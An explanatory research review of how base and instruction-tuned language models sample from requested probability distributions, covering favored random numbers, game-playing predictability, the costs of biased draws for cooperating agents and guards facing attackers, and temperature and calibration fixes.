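The researchers also tested whether errors depended on how common the numbers themselves are. They estimated each number's frequency from Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens, because they didn't have the models' own training data. For base models on the marble prompts, errors tended to be larger when the two numbers differed more in frequency (correlations of 0.55 to 0.71). For the GPT models and Gemma 2 27B, errors tended to be smaller when the frequencies differed more (−0.40 to −0.61). Results for the other tuned models were mixed.

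But frequency may not be the cause. Small numbers are more common in text than large ones, so two numbers with very different frequencies usually differ a lot in size too. The more they differ in size, the further an even split is from the correct odds, and the closer always choosing the higher number is to them. Since the base models' splits were slightly too even on average and the GPT models mostly chose the higher number, we would expect correlations with these signs even if frequency had no effect.

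### Newer models

Jang and colleagues tested later models with stated probabilities and got similar results. When they asked GPT-4o to output A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it answered B in all 200. GPT-4o was therefore using the probabilities to identify the more likely option, then giving that option every time. Based on its scores, the odds of A over B were about 2.5 million to 1, compared with about 665 to 1 when the prompt stated no probabilities, so stating them made its choice even more extreme.

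In the same 70/30 test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 missed the target by a total variation distance of about 0.30, which is what a model would get by always giving the likelier option. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B did better, at 0.13 and 0.14. With target probabilities of 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10% for five options, all five models missed by at least 0.35.

The error can also favor the less likely option. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. For five of the six kinds of distribution tested, the model correctly named the distribution and its parameters at least 90% of the time, so a general failure to understand such prompts doesn't explain the error. Larger tuned models were no better at sampling.

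Jang and colleagues also tested base models, which the original inference is about. With three solved examples in the prompt, the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B missed a 70/30 target by 0.15, 0.03 and 0.08. An even split would have missed by 0.20, so the stated odds had some effect on their output.

With five options at 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10%, however, these models missed by 0.30, 0.32 and 0.36. An even split would have missed by 0.30, so the stated odds brought them no closer to the target. A base model that tends towards an even split will look like a fair coin whether or not it uses the odds in the prompt, so a good result on a fair coin doesn't show that it can follow uneven odds.

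## How evenly do base and instruction-tuned models choose when told to pick at random?

When a prompt asks for a random choice among equal options, base models spread their probability far more evenly than their instruction-tuned versions do. Their spread is still uneven, and how uneven depends heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt. Base models also often match the odds poorly when the prompt asks for uneven ones. Their evenness on equal options may therefore come from uncertainty about the next token rather than from following the instruction to be random.

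### One random number

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked two pairs of models to pick a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability. They read the probabilities of the first output token instead of sampling. They turned off the tuned models' usual reasoning before the answer, because a model may already have chosen a digit while reasoning. The table shows the results for the 7B versions of Olmo 3, in percent.

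| Digit | Base | Think |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.28 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 5.86 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 8.01 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 13.20 | 69.39 |
| 4 | 13.62 | 4.44 |
| 5 | 12.40 | 8.29 |
| 6 | 9.96 | 0.07 |
| 7 | 11.65 | 15.48 |
| 8 | 9.36 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 5.68 | 0.22 |

The base model gives five digits more than 10% each, and the excesses add up to about 11 points, so its total variation distance from an even spread is 0.11. The Think model's distance is 0.65, and it gives the digit 3 a probability of 69%. Someone who knew these probabilities and guessed the most likely digit would be right 14% of the time with the base model and 69% of the time with the Think model, compared with 10% for a fair draw.

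The Qwen3 8B pair gave a similar result. The base version's distance was 0.12, while the tuned version's was 0.77, with 66% on one digit and 31% on another. The base model's probabilities are coarse, with three digits at exactly 13.53% and three others at exactly 10.54%. The software probably rounded the model's scores to multiples of 0.25, and one step changes the odds between two digits by 28%.

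Gu and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the ten digits to add up to 100%, which hides how often a model would have written something other than a digit. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, also measured how often this happens, in 18 families of open models with at most 8 billion parameters. The prompt asks for a random integer between 1 and $N$, where $N$ is 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100, and tells the model to reply with only the number.

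A number can take more than one token, so Ansari computed the probability of each number $n$ as

$$P(n) = \sum_{v}\Bigl[\prod_i P(v_i \mid \text{prompt}, v_{<i})\Bigr]\,P(\text{stop} \mid \text{prompt}, v)$$

$v$ runs over two spellings of the number, with and without a space in front. The product multiplies the probabilities of the spelling's tokens, and the last factor is the probability that the model stops there. Without that factor, $P(1)$ would include cases where the model writes 17 as "1" and then "7". The sum of $P(n)$ over all the numbers is the probability of a valid answer, and dividing each $P(n)$ by this sum gives the distribution over valid answers. The method has no sampling error. In a check against 5,000 sampled answers from one small model, the most likely number had a computed probability of 0.579 and a sampled frequency of 0.587.

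At $N = 30$, the base version of Mistral 7B came closest to an even spread, with a distance of 0.061, but only 2.7% of its output was a number on its own. Ansari excluded models whose share of valid answers was below 10%. This left 15 pairs of base and tuned models, and the tuned version chose less evenly in all 15. The table shows eight of these pairs at $N = 30$, where the largest possible distance is 0.967.

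| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Likeliest number, base | Likeliest number, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.110 | 0.784 | 22 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.475 | 0.924 | 17 | 17 |
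| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.498 | 0.739 | 17 | 14 |

Base OLMo-2 7B gave its most likely number a probability of 4.5%, compared with 3.3% for an even spread, and 99.5% of its output was a valid number. Tuned Gemma 3 4B gave the number 17 a probability of 0.9996. The base models also differ a lot from each other. Their median distance from an even spread was about 0.19, but base Qwen2.5 1.5B was further away than tuned SmolLM2.

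The wording of the prompt and the range of options can matter as much as the model. The base version of Qwen3 8B scored 0.12 in the test with ten digits and 0.475 in this one, where it gave 17 a probability of 20%. A good result on one prompt therefore doesn't show that a base model chooses evenly in general.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found a difference in the same direction by sampling from larger models. They compared the 8B and 70B base models of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions of each. One was Meta's Instruct model. The other three followed the Tulu 3 recipe, one with SFT, one with DPO and one with the whole recipe, which adds reinforcement learning. Each model produced 1,500 valid numbers from 0 to 10.

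The base models were clearly less uniform than Python's random number generator, and the tuned models were roughly ten or more times further from uniform than the base models on a chi-squared measure. The SFT version was the most even of the tuned models, which fits the gradual decline that Jang and colleagues measured from stage to stage in OLMo-2. The 70B models were less uniform than the 8B models, including the base versions.

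### Which numbers they favor

If tuning only sharpened the distribution, the base model's most likely number would stay the most likely, but it did so in only three of Ansari's 15 pairs at $N = 30$. Some of the changes may be due to the prompts, since the base models saw two solved examples and the tuned models got their chat template with the start of the answer already filled in. Such a difference could easily change which number is most likely when the distribution is nearly flat.

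Prompt wording is less likely to explain the biggest reversals. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B gave 17 a probability of 17.8%, while the tuned version gave it 0.04% and put almost all the probability on 15. Tuning had the opposite effect on Gemma 3 4B, raising the probability of 17 from 3.1%, slightly below an even share, to nearly 100%. Olmo 3 shows a smaller reversal. Its base model made 4 slightly more likely than 3, while its Think model made 3 almost 16 times as likely as 4. Tuning therefore seems to add new preferences as well as sharpen old ones, as Lovering and colleagues found with their interval prompts.

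Ansari separated two habits that fit this distinction. The first, avoiding the ends of the range, was already present in base models and grew stronger with tuning. Base models answered 1 or $N$ between 30% and 60% as often as an average number in between, and tuning pushed this below 0.1%. The second, avoiding round numbers, appeared only after tuning. Excluding $N$, base models gave multiples of 10 between 92% and 112% of their even share, while tuned models gave them 12% of it at $N = 20$, 6% at $N = 30$ and almost nothing at $N = 100$. The figure for $N = 100$ is the most reliable because it covers nine numbers, while the one for $N = 20$ covers only the number 10.

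The tuned models share a favorite number only for short ranges. Most chose 3 when the range was 1 to 5 and 7 when it was 1 to 10, but for longer ranges no number was the favorite in more than 42% of the tuned conditions. The probability of 17, which has a reputation as the typical "random" number, rose in ten pairs and fell in five.

People also favor 7. Ansari cites a 1976 paper by the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, who pooled their own survey with three earlier ones and found that 28.4% of 1,770 people chose 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9. They suggested that 7 looks spontaneous because people rule out the endpoints, the midpoint, even numbers and multiples of 3. The tuned models avoid endpoints, as this explanation predicts, but they hardly avoid midpoints, and the explanation doesn't cover round numbers.

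Post-training data may contain such human habits. Ansari did not test this, saying that none of the models' post-training data is public. But Jang and colleagues describe the whole OLMo-2 pipeline as released, so someone could probably test it on that model.

Ansari used one English prompt and no closed models. For larger and closed models, the closest evidence comes from Jang and colleagues, who called each model 200 times, asking for a number from 1 to 100. GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 every time. GPT-5.4 was much more even. It returned 59 different numbers, and the most frequent, 73, came up in only 11% of calls.

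A tuned model can also be nearly fair on one request and far off on another. Gemini 3 Flash deviated from a fair coin by 0.055, close to the 0.03 a fair coin would average by chance over 200 tosses. The same model deviated from an even spread by 0.60 when asked for a number from 1 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same side of the coin in all 200 calls.

### Sequences and games

When a model writes several random numbers in one answer, it can choose later numbers to balance the earlier ones. West and Potts asked the same ten Llama models for sequences of ten numbers from 0 to 10, and all of them came closer to uniform overall than when asked for a single number. At 70B, three of the four tuned versions came closer than the base model, with chi-squared values of 18 to 23, compared with 29 for the base model. Uniform random draws would average about 10.

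Equal totals don't make a sequence random, though. In ten fair draws from eleven numbers, the chance that no number repeats is $11!/11^{10}$, or about one in 650. Yet every tuned model most often produced sequences with no repeats. The base models most often produced three repeats, as Python did. People also avoid repeats when they try to be random. Anyone who knows this habit can rule out the numbers a tuned model has already used, so the last numbers of its sequence are easy to guess.

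West and Potts then tested two games in which a predictable player loses. In rock-paper-scissors, the model played 500 games of ten rounds against a program that read the model's next-token probabilities and played the move that beat the model's most likely move. In hide-and-seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the program searched the most likely one. The prompts described the game and the rounds played so far. A player who chose evenly would lose a third of the rounds in the first game and a seventh in the second.

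The program always acts against the model's most likely choice, so the model loses a share of rounds roughly equal to the average probability of that choice. The table gives these shares in percent.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even play | 33.3 | 14.3 | 33.3 | 14.3 |
| Base | 47.9 | 33.1 | 49.4 | 24.5 |
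| Tulu, SFT | 51.4 | 59.1 | 47.7 | 46.9 |
| Tulu, DPO | 58.1 | 75.0 | 55.2 | 65.1 |
| Tulu, full recipe | 61.4 | 77.6 | 55.9 | 66.8 |
| Llama Instruct | 57.8 | 56.5 | 67.1 | 69.0 |

In hide-and-seek, the base models are the hardest to find, but the program caught the 70B base model nearly twice as often as it would catch an even player. In rock-paper-scissors, the base and SFT models both played their likeliest move about half the time. West and Potts rank the base model first at both sizes because they score models by wins minus losses. At 70B, however, the base model lost slightly more often than the SFT version and came out ahead only because it won more of the remaining rounds. The split between wins and ties in those rounds depends on which of the other two moves a model prefers, not on how evenly it plays.

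The tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no consistent pattern. The prompts are a possible confound, because West and Potts say the wording may have differed slightly for base models, which often need a request framed as text to continue.

### Describing odds without drawing from them

Tuned models can usually state the distribution a prompt calls for. Jang and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on the same five targets they used for OLMo-2. When they asked for one draw per call, the average distance from the target over 200 calls was 0.52. When they asked for the probabilities and drew the samples with an ordinary program, it was 0.03. It was also 0.03 when they asked for a list of 20 draws in a single call.

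The lists match the target because the model arranges the entries to match it. Across ten calls, the 20 entries came in almost the same order, and for a fair coin, heads and tails tended to alternate. A list with one entry was as biased as a single draw, with a distance of 0.45 for the coin, while lists of two were exactly balanced. The model can therefore work out the right proportions, but the entries are not independent draws.

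One prompt told GPT-4o to imitate a sampling routine by making up a number between 0 and 1. For the 70/30 target, GPT-4o matched its number to the right option in all 200 answers, but the numbers were all between 0.23 and 0.65, below the cutoff of 0.7, so it always answered A. On two of the targets with five options, its answer matched its number in only 37.5% and 20% of cases.

Gu and colleagues show the same split in a sample of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning. The published summary gives each digit a probability of one in ten, then describes running a random number generator and getting a 3. The model answered 8.

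The gap also affects surveys in which a model stands in for people. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 descriptions of Americans and had it answer 100 Pew Research Center questions as each of them. In a smaller test, they repeated 100 pairings of person and question 50 times each, and GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57 of them. The pooled answers missed the real survey results by 0.46. GPT-4o did much better when asked once per question for the distribution of answers, missing by 0.22. That is still far more than the 0.03 for targets stated in the prompt, because here the model had to estimate what Americans think.

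### Following the instruction, or unsure what comes next?

Uneven odds can show whether a model is following the instruction to be random or has no idea which option comes next, but equal odds can't. Base models do much worse on uneven odds. On equal odds, in Jang and colleagues' tests, the base version of Mistral 7B was off by 0.11 on a fair coin and 0.15 on a choice from 1 to 5, while Llama 3.1 8B was off by 0.05 and 0.11.

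With target odds of 40, 10, 0, 10 and 40%, however, the base versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 missed by 0.33, 0.37 and 0.30. An even spread over all five options would miss by 0.40, so the stated odds had some effect. But a model that left out the 0% option and spread its probability evenly over the other four would miss by 0.30, and none of the three did better. On the other uneven target with five options, they did no better than an even spread. The 70/30 choice, where all three beat an even split, is the best evidence that base models use stated odds when they make a single draw.

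When the researchers asked the base version of Llama for a list of 20 draws, its distance fell from 0.30 to 0.11 on one of these targets and from 0.33 to 0.17 on the other, so the base models had not simply failed to understand the prompt. The gap between describing and sampling therefore exists before post-training, and tuning widens it.

Other results also point towards uncertainty. Avoiding 1 and $N$ is what we would expect from a model that predicts what a person would write, not from one that follows an instruction to choose evenly. In the games, the prompts West and Potts describe gave the state of play and asked for a move but not for randomness, yet the base models still spread their choices more widely than most tuned models.

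Base models don't simply reproduce people's favorites either. The base version of Olmo 3 gave 7 a probability of 11.7%, while 28.4% of people chose it in the surveys. Those people gave the first number that came to mind, whereas a request for a uniform random digit may lead the model to predict text like computer output or textbook exercises, where the digits are spread evenly. If so, the instruction does matter, because it affects what kind of text the model predicts.

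To help separate the explanations, researchers could ask a base model for a random digit and for a digit it can't know, such as the last digit of a stranger's phone number, and check whether the word "random" makes its probabilities any more even. None of these four studies includes that control for base models. If the evenness comes mostly from uncertainty, anything in the prompt that makes one option a more natural continuation will raise that option's probability, even if the prompt asks for a fair choice.

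## What does a biased draw cost an agent that needs to randomize?

Most decisions don't call for randomness, so a biased draw does no harm. Bias matters when several instances of a model get the same prompt but need to act differently, and when an opponent gains by predicting what the model will do. A small bias does almost no harm when the instances are cooperating, but it does far more when an opponent has studied the model's choices.

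### When randomizing pays

An agent choosing between an option worth 3 on average and one worth 2 should always take the first, because any mix of the two is worth less than 3. Missing information doesn't change this. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) notes that an agent acting alone never does strictly better by randomizing if it remembers everything it has seen and done.

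An exception can arise when a forgetful agent may face the same decision twice without being able to tell the two occasions apart, a condition Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) call absentmindedness. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, they repeat Isbell's 1957 proof that drawing at random at the moment of choice can beat every fixed plan only under this condition.

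Language models routinely meet this condition. Each instance of a model, meaning one running copy with its own conversation, has no memory of what other instances have done. If a program sends the same prompt to a model a thousand times, the model faces the same decision a thousand times. Isbell had already proposed a reading that fits this case, in which the decision maker is an organization whose members share the same interests and act on fixed instructions. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) adds privacy as a reason to build forgetful systems, giving the example of a medical system that looks for blood donors and deletes what it learned about unsuitable patients.

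At temperature 0, instances with the same prompt all act alike, apart from occasional rounding differences. Sampling lets them differ but doesn't guarantee it. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents started a programming project at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents trying to get a compiler to handle the Linux kernel. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so the 16 agents achieved no more than one would have.

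When instances can communicate, or when their prompts differ in some detail, a fixed rule can work better than randomizing because it can divide the work perfectly, which independent random draws can't guarantee. Earlier in the project, Carlini's agents avoided duplicate work by writing a file that claimed a task before they started it. For the kernel, he had each agent compile a different random subset of the files so that they worked on different bugs.

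Randomizing can also be harmful. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of ten robots that earn 1 if they all take action a, and slightly more if exactly one takes b while the other nine take c. If each robot takes b with probability 0.1 and c otherwise, the chance that exactly one takes b is only 0.39. Robots that all follow the same rule should therefore take a.

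### Two instances and two tasks

Emmons and colleagues also describe two identical self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The taxis can't coordinate, and if both take the same group, the other is left behind. Suppose that two instances of a model face such a choice and gain 1 if they pick different tasks and 0 otherwise. If each picks the first task with probability $p$, the expected gain is

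$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

If two instances each choose the first of two tasks with probability $p$, they choose different tasks with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is 0.50 at $p = 0.5$, 0.48 at $p = 0.6$ and 0.04 at $p = 0.98$. Under a fixed rule it is 0, because both instances choose the same task. With a fair coin, the instances gain on average half of what they could if they could agree on who does what.

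The gain can also be written as $0.5 - 2(p-0.5)^2$, so the loss grows with the square of the error. A probability that is off by 0.1 lowers the gain by 0.02, and one that is off by 0.01 lowers it by 0.0002. The error is squared because instances of one model have the same error. If the second instance had its own probability $q$, the gain would be $0.5 - 2(p-0.5)(q-0.5)$, and the loss would be proportional to the product of the two errors. The gain would then be 0.5 whenever either instance was unbiased, however biased the other was. Two models biased in opposite directions would do better than two unbiased ones.

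With the errors Jang and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B on a fair coin, two base instances would gain 0.495 and two tuned instances would gain 0.16. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which always chose the same side, would gain nothing.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, tested a longer version of this problem. Two instances of a model had ten steps to collect eight balls from a table. At each step, both chose a ball at the same time without communicating, and if they chose the same one, neither got it. At temperature 0, they never completed the task. After each collision, both revised their choice in the same way and collided again. Labeling one instance "Leader" and the other "Follower" made no difference at that temperature, because the labels didn't settle which instance should take which ball.

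Yuan and colleagues prove that two instances drawing from the same distribution over $K$ options pick different ones with probability at most $1 - 1/K$, which a uniform distribution achieves. With eight balls, that limit is 7/8. The probability of taking all eight balls in the minimum of four steps is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 0.27. But ten steps allow six collisions, and two instances that always drew uniformly from the remaining balls would finish within ten steps in about 98% of episodes.

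At temperature 0.7, instances of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that reasoned briefly before each choice finished only 41% of episodes, averaged over the table task and two others with the same rules. The gap between 98% and 41% reflects how far their choices were from even. It doesn't measure how well they would have done if they had tried to randomize, because the prompt didn't include an instruction to randomize. With instructions to work out a division of labor from the scene and their roles, they finished 99% of episodes.

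Instances of the same model can also duplicate each other's choices when they state their plans as probabilities. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to play one-round games against another instance of the same model and to give a probability for each action. They calculated the results from these stated probabilities, so sampling errors could not affect the scores. A score of 0 corresponds to the payoff at the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, and −1 to the worst possible outcome. In games that reward players for choosing different actions, several open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5.

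GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in these games. Two instances with the same probabilities couldn't score much above 0, so the instances must have answered differently. The researchers queried them as Player 1 and Player 2, which may have let them divide the actions. If so, the score came from a fixed rule based on the player's number and doesn't show that the model can randomize.

Bias helps when the instances have to make the same choice. In another version of the taxi example, each group is so large that it needs both taxis. The chance that both taxis go to the same place is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. This is lowest for a fair coin, at 0.5, and reaches 0.96 at $p = 0.98$.

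### The absent-minded driver

The right odds are not always even. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a driver who has to take the second highway exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

If he always exits, he gets 0, and if he never exits, he gets 1. Suppose instead that he continues at each exit with probability $p$. He gets home if he continues once and then exits, which has probability $p(1-p)$, and he reaches the motel with probability $p^2$. His expected payoff is

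$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

The payoff is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it is 1.33. A fair coin gives 1.25, and continuing with probability 0.98 gives 1.04, hardly better than never exiting. The loss is exactly $3(p - 2/3)^2$, so it again grows with the square of the error. This is typical when the payoff is a smooth curve and the best probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, because the curve is flat at its peak and small errors change the payoff very little.

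A model that turns the stated odds into certainty gets no benefit from randomizing here. If GPT-4o handled a two-thirds probability the way it handled the 70/30 choice, it would never exit and would get a payoff of 1.00. Errors as large as those the three base models made on that choice would lower the driver's expected payoff by between 0.003 and 0.07.

Piccione and Rubinstein consider the example a paradox, because the driver seems to have a reason to change his plan on the road. If he continues with probability 2/3, he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so at any exit he should assign probability 0.6 to being at the first. If he takes that 0.6 as fixed and chooses a new $p$ for both exits, the best value is 1/3. But a driver who always used $p = 1/3$ would average only 1.00.

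Aumann, Hart and Perry reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that the considerations at the two stages differ but are not inconsistent. One way to see this is to assume that the driver can change only his choice at the present exit and will continue with probability 2/3 at the other one. Exiting now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, where the 2 is the value of reaching the second exit with his original plan. These are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

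Emmons and colleagues prove that when teammates share a strategy and all receive the same payoff, no member can gain by being the only one to depart from it, provided that no small change to the shared strategy would improve the team's result. An instance that has correctly worked out the best odds therefore has no reason to override them. The remaining question is whether its draw follows those odds.

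### An opponent who watches

A security guard who can inspect only one of two sites at a time wants to be unpredictable, because an attacker who knows the guard's habits will go to the site inspected less often. If the guard inspects the first site with probability 0.6, the attacker chooses the second and succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the guard inspects each site with equal probability. An error of $\varepsilon$ in either direction raises the attacker's success rate by $\varepsilon$. Even a tiny error causes a proportional loss because the attacker responds to it. As a function of the inspection probability, the guard's worst-case result therefore has a sharp corner at its maximum.

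Game theorists call this loss exploitability. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines it as the amount an opponent playing the best response wins beyond the value of the game, which is what the opponent would win if both sides played perfectly. The table compares the loss from the same error in three problems. In the last column, the guard loses 1 for each successful attack.

| Error in the probability | Two instances, two tasks | Absent-minded driver | Guard of two sites |
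|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0075 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

With an error of 0.01, the guard loses 50 times as much as the two instances do. With an error of 0.30, it loses less than twice as much.

When the best odds are uneven, a player who flips a fair coin can be exploited too. *Failure to Mix* (2025) used a game in which the player and an opponent each choose heads or tails. The player wins if the choices match and loses if they differ, with \$1.50 at stake when she chooses heads and \$1.00 when she chooses tails. Her best strategy is to choose heads 40% of the time, which makes her average result zero whatever the opponent does. If she chooses heads with probability $p$, an opponent who knows $p$ can win an average of $2.5\,|p - 0.4|$ dollars per round. That is \$0.25 if she flips a fair coin and \$1.50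 if she always chooses heads.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 responded with a step function, switching abruptly from one option to the other instead of mixing them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 responded in more complicated ways that were also wrong. A base model that tends towards an even split would lose less than a model that always gives the same answer, but would still lose about a quarter of a dollar per round.

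Gu and colleagues tested how exploitable Gemini models are as guards. In 1,024 independent calls, they told the model it was a security patrol agent choosing one of four servers to inspect. The prompt said each server should have an equal chance so that an adaptive attacker couldn't exploit the agent. An attacker who knows how often the model inspects each server attacks the one it inspects least, so the attacker's success rate is 1 minus the lowest inspection frequency. That rate is 75% against a guard that inspects all four servers equally often.

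Attacks succeeded 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected server C in 70% of calls, B in about 30%, and A and D in a combined 0.3%. It would stop about one attack in a thousand, compared with one in four for a guard that chose servers uniformly at random.

Gu and colleagues calculated the success rates from the inspection frequencies, without running an attacker. This slightly overstates the rates, because even a fair guard inspects some server less than 25% of the time by chance. With 1,024 calls, the overstatement is only about 1.5 percentage points, so it explains almost none of the result.

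The rates are also for an attacker who knows the frequencies. The bias hurts the guard only if the attacker has a chance to learn about it. An attacker who picks one of the four servers at random succeeds 75% of the time against any guard, however biased. If the attacker always attacked C, Gemini 3.1 Pro would stop 70% of attacks, compared with 25% for a fair guard.

### The same ten probabilities in both problems

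The probabilities that the 7B versions of Olmo 3 gave the digits 0 to 9 let us compare the two problems. If two instances each choose one of ten tasks and want to avoid choosing the same one, the chance that they collide is the sum of the squared probabilities, $\sum_i p_i^2$. If one instance chooses which of ten sites to guard and the attacker goes to the site it is least likely to choose, the chance that the site is guarded is 5.68% for the base model and 0.02% for the Think model.

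| | Even draw | Olmo 3 base | Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two instances choose different tasks | 90.0% | 89.3% | 48.6% |
| Attacker succeeds against the guard | 90.0% | 94.3% | 99.98% |
| Guard stops the attack | 10.0% | 5.7% | 0.02% |

The base model's bias makes the two cooperating instances choose the same task less than one percentage point more often. It lets the attacker past the guard 4.3 percentage points more often, which cuts the number of attacks the guard stops by 43%. The Think model's instances choose the same task about half the time, and as a guard it stops one attack in 5,000. Qwen3 8B shows the same pattern. Its base model gives its least likely digit a probability of 4.98%, so an attacker who chose that digit would succeed 95% of the time.

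These figures are only an illustration, because the models were choosing digits, not tasks or sites. Gu and colleagues ran the patrol test on Gemini models, which have no public base versions, so there is no comparable measurement for a base model. The other evidence on base models suggests the odds would change with the prompt. In West and Potts's hide-and-seek game, a base model's choices were much less even than these digits.

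How much an attacker gains also depends on how quickly he can learn the guard's habits. Over 500 patrols, the base model would inspect its least likely site about 28 times, compared with 50 for an unbiased guard. Chance alone typically changes such counts by five to seven, so the attacker would need to watch several hundred patrols to be reasonably sure a site was neglected. With the Think model, which chooses one site 69% of the time, ten patrols would be enough to see which site to avoid.

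If the model is open-weight and the attacker can guess the prompt, he can run the model himself instead of watching patrols. He can then read the probabilities directly, as the program that played against West and Potts's models did.

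## Can a fair draw be recovered from a model's own sampling?

A program can turn a biased model's answers into an exactly fair coin if it makes separate calls and combines the results itself. Changing the temperature can't do this, and neither can methods for repairing calibration on factual questions. A model that makes all its draws in one conversation can't do it reliably either.

### Raising the temperature

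Kadavath and colleagues corrected most of the miscalibration in their RLHF assistant by setting the temperature to 2.5. They also mention an earlier test of gender bias, in which assistants with the same kind of training scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. Both results suggest that this training sharpens a model's probabilities.

A biased coin needs a far larger correction. Temperature divides the logarithm of the odds between two options by $T$. If a model gives heads 98% and tails 2%, the odds are 49 to 1. At $T = 2.5$ they become $49^{1/2.5}$, or 4.7 to 1, so heads still comes up 83% of the time. The temperature that would bring this coin to 55/45 is

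$$T = \frac{\ln(0.98/0.02)}{\ln(0.55/0.45)} = \frac{3.89}{0.20} \approx 19$$

Getting to 51/49 would take a temperature of about 97, and no temperature gives exactly 50/50.

Well before that, the model would stop answering with heads or tails. Suppose the vocabulary contains 100,000 other tokens, each a billionth as likely as heads. At $T = 1$, they make up 0.01% of the draws. At $T = 2.5$ they make up about 95%, and at $T = 19$ only about one draw in 19,000 is heads or tails. Real vocabularies are less uniform, so these figures are only an illustration. Calibration tests avoid this problem by counting only the answer options, whereas a model that samples from its whole vocabulary can draw any token. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, for example, calculates the confidence in a letter by dividing its probability by the total for A to D.

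A single temperature also changes every other choice the model makes. In the tests by Jang and colleagues, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B almost matched a 70/30 target but split 91/9 on a fair coin toss. At $T = 2.5$, the coin toss would improve to 72/28, but the 70/30 choice would shift to 58/42.

Gu and colleagues tested whether any decoding setting could make Qwen3 models follow a requested distribution. They tried temperatures from 0 to 2, then up to 10, and a range of cutoffs for top-p (nucleus) and top-k sampling. The draws failed a statistical test of fit to the target every time. Higher temperatures brought the draws closer to the target, but at the highest ones the models often failed to answer in the required format. Temperature also affected the reasoning these models usually do before answering.

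But the test was strict, so failing it doesn't mean the draws were far off. With 1,024 draws, the number Gu and colleagues used for their main results, even the base version of Olmo 3 would almost certainly fail, although its distance from an even spread of digits was only 0.11. They also changed one setting at a time and left the others at the recommended values, so they didn't test a high temperature with no cutoffs.

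### Repairs for factual confidence

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* proposes calibration-aware fine-tuning. The paper applies it to four models that had been through RLHF or DPO, training them further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with the cross-entropy loss on the correct letter. On new questions from the same sources, the ECE fell from 14.2–20.1% to 2.4–6.5%, and accuracy rose slightly. On a different benchmark, fitting a temperature worked slightly better than this training for two of the models and much worse for the other two.

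If the base model is available, it can serve as a guide to how confident the tuned model should be. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared which answer option the two versions favored at every layer, without using the correct answers. When both versions ended up with the same option, they mostly agreed across layers, and the tuned model was just more confident at the end. When they ended up with different options, their predictions split sharply at a layer partway through. The first case resembles sharpening, and the second resembles a new preference.

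Luo and colleagues used both patterns to fit one temperature for the tuned model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ECE on MMLU fell from 10.8% to 2.9%, close to the 1.5% they reached by fitting a temperature using the correct answers. The temperature lowers the model's confidence in an answer that post-training changed, but it doesn't restore the base model's answer.

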